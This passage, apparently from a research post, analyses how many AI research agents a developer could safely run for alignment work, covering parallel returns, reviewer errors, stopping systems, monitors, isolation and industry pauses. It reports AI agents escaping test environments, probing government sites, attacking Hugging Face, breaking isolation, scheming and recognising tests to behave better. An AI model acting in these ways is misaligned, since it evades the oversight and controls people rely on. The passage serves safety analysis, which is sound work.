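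The benefit of using another company's model as a reviewer is less clear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were substantially more similar when the models came from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between frontier models from different companies as between three of Google's Gemini models. Adding weaker open models provided more independent information, but on the 400 pairs, the mixed group's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three strong judges because weak judges make more mistakes.

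AI systems might do better by arguing with one another than by voting. Debate is one of several methods for helping people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue opposite sides, and a person decides who is right. The hope is that the honest side can always point out the flaw in a false argument. Irving described an experiment at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Some debaters won with long, plausible, false arguments in which neither side could find the mistake. Irving says this problem still has no good solution and could affect any method in which AI systems help supervise themselves.

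Bowkis and colleagues say that debate and similar methods break a question into smaller ones but don't provide a good way to recombine answers that share hidden assumptions. Debaters could examine ten studies one at a time, find each sound, and still miss a shared assumption that could make all ten wrong.

They suggest one method that would leave people much less to check. An agent would regularly condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies. A separate agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the developer would reward condensed versions that made this possible. But a faithful summary of mistaken research contains the same mistake, so the method would make errors easier to look for but wouldn't remove them.

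### Which errors shrink when the deployment does

A developer worried about misleading research might simply run fewer copies of the same model. That would reduce some of these errors and leave others as they are:

| Source of error | Effect of running fewer copies |
|---|---|
| Reviewers hurry, or approve work they haven't read | Shrinks, if the number of reviewers stays the same |
| A search through many arguments turns up one that is convincing but wrong | Shrinks |
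| An assessment cites too many studies for anyone to see how they are connected | Shrinks |
| All copies have the same blind spot | Stays the same |
| Training has taught the model to make mistakes that reviewers miss | Stays the same |
| A test measures the wrong thing | Stays the same |
| People can't follow the argument | Stays about the same, since it depends mostly on the model's ability |

The errors in the top three rows come from having too much work for too few reviewers. A developer can reduce them without shutting down any copies, by hiring more reviewers or limiting how many results the agents submit. The errors in the other rows would affect a team of five agents almost as much as a team of ten thousand.

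Using fewer agents can make a safety assessment less reliable. Suppose a developer has several different ways to test whether a model is safe, each with an independent 10% chance of giving a misleading result. If it has enough agents to run only two of the tests, the chance that both mislead is 1%. If it can run five, the chance that all five mislead is 0.001%. Extra copies add almost nothing to the assessment, however, unless they produce different kinds of evidence.

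The argument by Bowkis and colleagues is therefore a serious objection to automating alignment research, but only partly an objection to using many copies. Even one copy could be dangerous if reviewers can't recognise a wrong safety assessment. Reviewers who can might safely oversee a very large deployment, provided that its agents submit only as many decisive claims as people have time to check.

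Researchers could measure how well reviewers catch errors. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about an earlier paper by the same author, describes a proposal to give AI safety researchers faulty outputs without warning and see whether they notice. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a version in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Hiding the same errors in collections of ten, a hundred and a thousand papers would show how much of the difficulty comes from volume. If reviewers missed some errors even among ten papers, those errors would be dangerous at any size of deployment.

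## Whether fewer or slower research agents could do enough

A developer worried about the size of its research deployment can run fewer copies, slow them down, spread their work over more months, keep them apart or give them different problems. Most of these changes make the research take longer, but some add far more time than others for the same gain in safety.

### The cost of a hundredfold cut

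Suppose 10,000 copies would finish a body of alignment research in a month, and the developer runs 100 copies instead. If the rate of research is proportional to the number of copies to the power λ (the parallel returns exponent), the work takes 100^λ times as long, which is 100 times if λ is 1, 10 times if it is 0.5, and about 4 times if it is 0.3. Nobody has a good estimate of λ for alignment research, so the table covers a wide range.

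| λ | Time with 100 copies | Copies needed to finish in three months | Copies needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 months | 3,300 | 830 |
| 0.7 | 25 months | 2,100 | 290 |
| 0.5 | 10 months | 1,100 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 4 months | 260 | 3 |

A developer whose rivals are three months behind doesn't have enough time for the hundredfold cut in any of these rows. It could still shut down almost nine-tenths of its copies if λ is 0.5, or two-thirds if λ is 1.

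A longer delay could make the hundredfold cut workable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. With the hundredfold cut, the work takes less than one year if λ is below about 0.54 and less than two years if λ is below about 0.69. If λ is 1, it takes more than eight years.

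These results assume that 10,000 copies would need a month, but nobody knows how much research remains to be done. If 10,000 copies would need a year, 100 copies would need four years even if λ is 0.3. The formula also becomes unreliable when the cut in copies is very large. The last figure in the table implies that three copies do a twelfth as much research as 10,000, which is hard to believe for any project with many separate experiments.

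### The same work over more months

If λ is 1, the small team uses as much total agent time as the large one. Ten thousand copies running for four weeks and 100 copies running for 400 weeks both supply 40,000 agent-weeks. At the invented rate used earlier, one incident per 10,000 agent-weeks, each deployment causes four incidents on average. Spreading the work over more time doesn't reduce that number if incidents are independent and nobody responds to them.

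With the small team, people have time to respond before many more incidents occur. Suppose the developer takes two weeks to find and fix the cause of an incident, and the fix removes 90% of the risk. In the large deployment, the first incident comes after about a week, two more happen during the repair, and the final week adds an expected 0.1, for a total of about 3.1 incidents. In the small deployment, the first incident comes after about 100 weeks, the repair period adds only 0.02, and the remaining 298 weeks add about 0.3, for a total of about 1.3.

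But the developer could get the same total from the large deployment by stopping every copy during the repair. The research would then finish two weeks late instead of taking almost eight years. Running fewer copies is therefore a substitute for being able to stop a large number of them quickly, but it delays the research far more.

OpenAI has built a central service called Control Room that can stop research tasks, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The service gives every research task an identifier, and the software running the model must get the service's permission before it returns an answer. Once someone decides to stop a task, the model stops writing within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests from frontier research until it recovers. Any task in which a model acts as an agent needs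 an approved safety justification.

Ten thousand copies run for a total of about 97 agent-hours in 35 seconds and 1.2 million in five days, which is roughly how long OpenAI's agents used their message board in July. The delay before anyone notices a problem therefore matters far more than the delay in stopping the copies. OpenAI uses a second model to monitor each frontier training run, and says this monitor caught the September incident in which a model in training contacted an outside chatbot.

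A small deployment is safer when detection is slow, because fewer copies are running before anyone notices a problem. It also causes fewer incidents when λ is below 1. If λ is 0.5, 100 copies finish in 40 weeks and use 4,000 agent-weeks, so they cause 0.4 incidents on average instead of four. Neither advantage helps much if the first incident is a catastrophe, or if the harm is a mistaken safety assessment that nobody recognises.

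The developer would also have to keep using the model it started with, because a slow project that upgrades its agents at every opportunity may lose the safety it gained by being small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents, as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, 100 copies of next year's model could be more dangerous than 10,000 copies of this year's.

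### Slower copies

Slowing each copy usually reduces research output more than cutting the number of copies by the same factor. If copies spend all their time thinking, running them at a hundredth of the speed makes the work take 100 times as long, whatever λ is. Running a hundredth as many copies makes it take only ten times as long if λ is 0.5. With the same λ, 1,000 copies at ten times human speed do about three times as much research as 10,000 at human speed, though both groups write the same amount of text per hour.

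Slowing copies down delays research much less when they spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Suppose an agent thinks for ten minutes and then trains a small model for two hours. Halving its thinking speed lengthens each cycle from 130 minutes to 140, or by 8%. Even at a tenth of the speed, a cycle takes 220 minutes, which is 1.7 times as long. Theoretical work with no experiments would take ten times as long at that speed.

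The purpose of slowing an agent is to let people intervene, and a developer can do that by requiring approval only before consequential actions, such as starting a large training run or sending a file to another copy. Suppose each copy needs one approval every 93 minutes, and each approval takes a person ten minutes. A hundred copies running around the clock would then need about 1,550 approvals a day, which would occupy 32 people working eight-hour days. Ten thousand copies would need about 3,200 people. Human approval of consequential actions is therefore realistic for a hundred copies but almost certainly not for ten thousand.

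### Keeping copies apart

A developer could instead keep all 10,000 copies and stop them from communicating. Whether this preserves most of the benefit depends on how much the research builds on earlier results.

When only one idea in a thousand works, isolated copies are as likely to find one that works as copies that communicate, provided they try different ideas. Somebody only has to compare the scores at the end. Isolation does more harm when progress depends on agents improving one another's methods. In the sycophancy experiment with five agents, the isolated team kept about three-quarters of the benefit, but the loss could be larger in a group of thousands, where there is more to share.

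Copies can also share results through a checkpoint. Suppose a problem takes ten rounds of improvement, with a day of work in each. Agents that share freely finish in ten days. If people or monitoring software spend two days checking the results between rounds, the project takes 28 days, almost three times as long. But a hidden plan or a corrupted file then has to get past nine checks to spread through the whole project.

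A thousand agents in teams of ten could talk freely within each team and submit only the team's best result, leaving 100 results to check per round instead of 1,000. This seems better to me than either a single connected group or a thousand isolated copies, at least for problems where results can be scored. It doesn't fix a fault that all the copies share, and it relies on isolation, which capable agents have already broken once. OpenAI had disconnected its models from the internet when it resumed training on 1 October 2026.

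### Choosing what the copies work on

The number of copies a developer needs also depends on which research it automates first. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people judge it. Some work only has to improve a clear numerical measure. Normal science produces experiments and mathematics that people have established ways of checking. People have to judge conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting, mostly by thinking about it, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way.

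He proposes automating the empirical part of alignment research first and using it to improve the methods people use to judge the rest. Small teams already do well on work that can be scored, so a cautious developer could start with research that makes a larger deployment safer, such as better monitors, and add copies only as those methods of judging prove reliable.

The choice of problem also affects what kind of agent the developer has to run. Carlsmith doubts that an agent studying, say, the inner workings of a model needs to know much about its wider situation or have long-term goals of its own. It could carry out limited tasks with near-term targets. A thousand such agents would be less likely to scheme than a thousand that each pursue a project for months. If a developer suspects that its agents are scheming anyway, Carlsmith would confine them to work that people can check very thoroughly,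 and only until they had done enough research to rule scheming out, though he calls even this scary.

A small deployment might be worth running even if it doesn't solve alignment. Carlsmith points out that automated research can also produce evidence of danger, which could persuade companies and governments to slow down. A hundred agents that demonstrated a serious fault in a leading model might gain researchers more time than ten thousand agents could save by working faster.

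### Whether rivals would wait

One objection to all of these delays is that other companies will keep going. If a careful developer uses its whole lead for slow research, a less careful one may build the dangerous system first. The careful developer's research would then help only if the rival adopted it.

Recent evidence strengthens this objection, because faster progress shortens a lead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted, but its main findings are public. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, measured on the company's own index, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If a rival sped up by the same factor, it could close a gap in a little over six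 months that would previously have taken it a year.

METR warns that the index may overstate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify. METR also gives little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Faster progress at one company also does not mean that its rivals have sped up.

The usual reply to the objection is that developers should slow down together. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported that in mid-2026 Anthropic called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic wanted the pause to be collective because a single laboratory that stopped would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. Leading laboratories in several countries would therefore have to stop under the same conditions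 and be able to verify that the others had stopped.

That reasoning applies more strongly to stopping capabilities research than to running fewer alignment agents. A developer can slow its alignment agents without slowing its products or falling behind commercially. But it would get less alignment research done, and it may need that research before its own next model. Its deadline for the research therefore depends as much on its own capabilities team as on its rivals.

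### How much time developers bought in 2026

In September, Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees. He also proposed that democratic countries coordinate limits on the rate of progress, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about their risks. He now considers current models an almost endless source of such lessons, which is a good reason to expect an extra year to be more useful today than it was then.

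By that time OpenAI had already stopped some of its work. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI paused again in September, its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It resumed on 1 October, so the second pause lasted weeks at most.

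Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without an incident to prompt it. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said the company would wait longer if its safety work was unsatisfactory. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time.

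Six more weeks would help, but the deployment still couldn't be very small. Adding them to the one-month deadline in the earlier example would let the developer cut 10,000 copies to about 4,200 if λ is 1, or to about 1,800 if λ is 0.5.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. It can still use the model for alignment research during the wait, which gives that research a two-week head start. At 15 times human speed, the figure from the 2023 calculation, each copy could do as much thinking in those two weeks as a person does in 210 days, though it would still have to wait for experiments.

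Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, considers the new commitment hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and the commitment to slowing to 85. To be optimistic, he supposes that recursive self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach the level that concerns him.

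Six 14-day waits total 84 days, less than the four months that 100 copies would need in the most favourable row of the table. Amodei recommends that a law require waits of 60 to 90 days. Six of those would take 360 to 540 days, roughly the year or more that he asked for in September. This range overstates the delay, because the company could use older models for capabilities research during each wait and might have spent part of that time on other preparations anyway.

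A law would have to bind Anthropic's rivals to have that effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation with speed limits on self-improvement, but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this seems to be an objection to an American pause that China doesn't join, and asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Zvi also thinks the American lead is large enough to make that risk manageable.

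A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and offers a starting point for shared safety standards. It is encouraging that two close competitors asked for limits on the same day. But the delays developers have imposed on themselves so far have lasted weeks, and a hundredfold smaller deployment would probably require delays of months or years.

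### Restricting alignment research alone

A different objection is that cutting the number of alignment agents would remove little danger, because developers run so many agents for other purposes. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, 3,600 of them on safety, as in the earlier rough estimate for Anthropic. At one incident per 10,000 agent-weeks, the 30,000 agents would cause three incidents a week. Cutting the safety agents to 36 would lower that to 2.6 but, if λ is 0.5, would make their research ten times slower.

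The company could prevent as many incidents by shutting down about 14% of its other agents. With the same λ, that would slow the other work by only 7%. On these numbers, a company that wants fewer agents should cut them from almost any other work before cutting them from alignment research.

The comparison assumes that all agents are equally dangerous. Alignment agents may have closer access to the systems that train and test new models, and some have to study dangerous behaviour. But they make up only 12% of the agents, so each would have to be about seven times as dangerous as the others for them to account for half the risk. Agents on a few projects with unusual access could be that dangerous, which suggests restricting those projects rather than alignment research in general.

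The objection fails if alignment research adds a great many copies. Going from 30,000 agents to 130,000 would raise expected incidents from three a week to 13. It would then be misleading to say the company already runs agents at scale and has little more to lose.

Moving existing agents from capabilities to alignment could slow capabilities progress as well as add alignment labour. METR estimates that AI use accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration, though it is very unsure of this figure. If so, without AI assistance the company would advance at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of 1.9, and progress that now takes a year would take about 19 months. A developer could gain some of those seven months by giving up only part of its AI assistance.

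Companies may not do this, however. Critics of the plan to automate alignment research point out that AI companies already employ thousands of human researchers and assign only a small share of them to alignment. They see no reason for the companies to treat human-level AI researchers differently. In their view, the second-placed company will still be only a few months behind when such systems arrive, so the leader will have the same excuse for postponing safety work that it has now.

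A constant share might be enough, because the alignment workforce would become more capable as the rest of the workforce did. Shortages of computing power might also slow capabilities research more than alignment research, since capabilities research tends to need larger experiments. Anthropic estimates that safety gets a larger share of its AI-driven research than of its AI research as a whole, which is slight evidence that companies won't simply divide AI labour the way they divide human labour. But that share is only about 12%, far less than in the plan where a developer turns most of its AI labour to alignment at the critical moment. The November staff transfers are more relevant to that plan than any forecast, and they show that a company will move people when it has decided to wait.

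### If automation favours capabilities anyway

Lermen argues that AI agents will speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research, partly because capabilities research has better measures of success. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the best published score rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Such a score is harder for a model to fake than good intentions are.

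Alignment tests also become less trustworthy when models recognise them. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned that it was probably in a test in about 1% of cases, but researchers found signs of this awareness in its internal activity in 29%. When they suppressed those signs, its behaviour got modestly worse. An agent that searches for the training method with the best alignment score might therefore find one that mainly teaches models to recognise tests.

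Alignment research also has to answer questions that capabilities research can ignore, such as what it means for a system to accept correction, or how it should act when two people with authority over it disagree.

Agents' success with known failures suggests that Lermen understates how much of alignment can be usefully measured. But his conclusion may well be right on balance, and it affects the case for running more copies. Suppose people working without agents would reach a dangerous level of capability in ten years, and that agents make capabilities research three times as fast but alignment research only one and a half times as fast. The table shows how much alignment progress is made before the dangerous level arrives, in years of unassisted work.

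| | Alignment without agents | Alignment with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities without agents | 10 | 15 |
| Capabilities with agents | 3.3 | 5 |

If automation favours capabilities, removing agents from both kinds of research doubles alignment progress, from 5 years' worth to 10. Removing them only from alignment research leaves the least alignment progress. Lermen's argument is therefore a reason to limit research agents in general, starting with capabilities agents. It supports cutting alignment agents alone only if those agents are themselves likely to cause a disaster.

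Carlsmith takes some comfort in capabilities research also including work that is hard to judge. Companies that want to automate that research, or other sciences, will have to invest in better ways of evaluating AI output, and alignment researchers can use those methods. But he cautions that mistakes in other fields may matter less, so methods good enough for those fields may not be good enough for alignment. He adds that if automated capabilities research takes off before automation of the other sciences does, methods from those sciences may arrive too late to help.

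### Work that no number of copies could do

More labour may not help with the hardest conceptual problems. Current agents did poorly on open questions, and more copies of the same model might well make the same mistakes. Carlsmith also grants that even unlimited research at the level of top human experts might not be enough to align a superintelligence.

This is a serious objection to relying on automation, but it doesn't justify a large deployment. If λ for such work is close to zero, 100 copies make almost as much progress as 10,000, so running only 100 loses very little. The developer might do better to spend the computing power on longer reasoning by a few copies, or on a more varied set of models.

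The best reply is that other research can help conceptual work. If experiments improve the methods for judging conceptual work, as Carlsmith hopes, large numbers of copies running experiments would contribute to it indirectly. He leaves open how well those methods will work.

He thinks that even a developer with AI that matches the best human alignment researchers could fail for lack of time, computing power or attention from its leaders. He describes hurried alignment research in the middle of an intelligence explosion as extremely dangerous, so he still wants restraint in building more capable AI.

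If automated research proves too dangerous or too weak, the other options he lists mostly need time as well. Developers can't control whether alignment is easy or whether dangerous AI is far away, but they could agree to a long pause and leave the research to people, perhaps with abilities enhanced biologically or through brain-computer interfaces. Enhanced researchers might be more able than any today and still have human values, but the enhancements would take a long time to develop, and nobody could quickly make copies of the researchers.

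Carlsmith's fastest alternative is whole brain emulation, in which a computer simulates a particular person's brain in enough detail to think as that person does. Existing AI systems might help develop it. Emulations could start with human values instead of having to learn them, and they could run quickly and in large numbers. He expects most versions of this plan to need significant restraint too. A developer with one trustworthy emulated researcher would still have to decide whether it was safe to run ten thousand.
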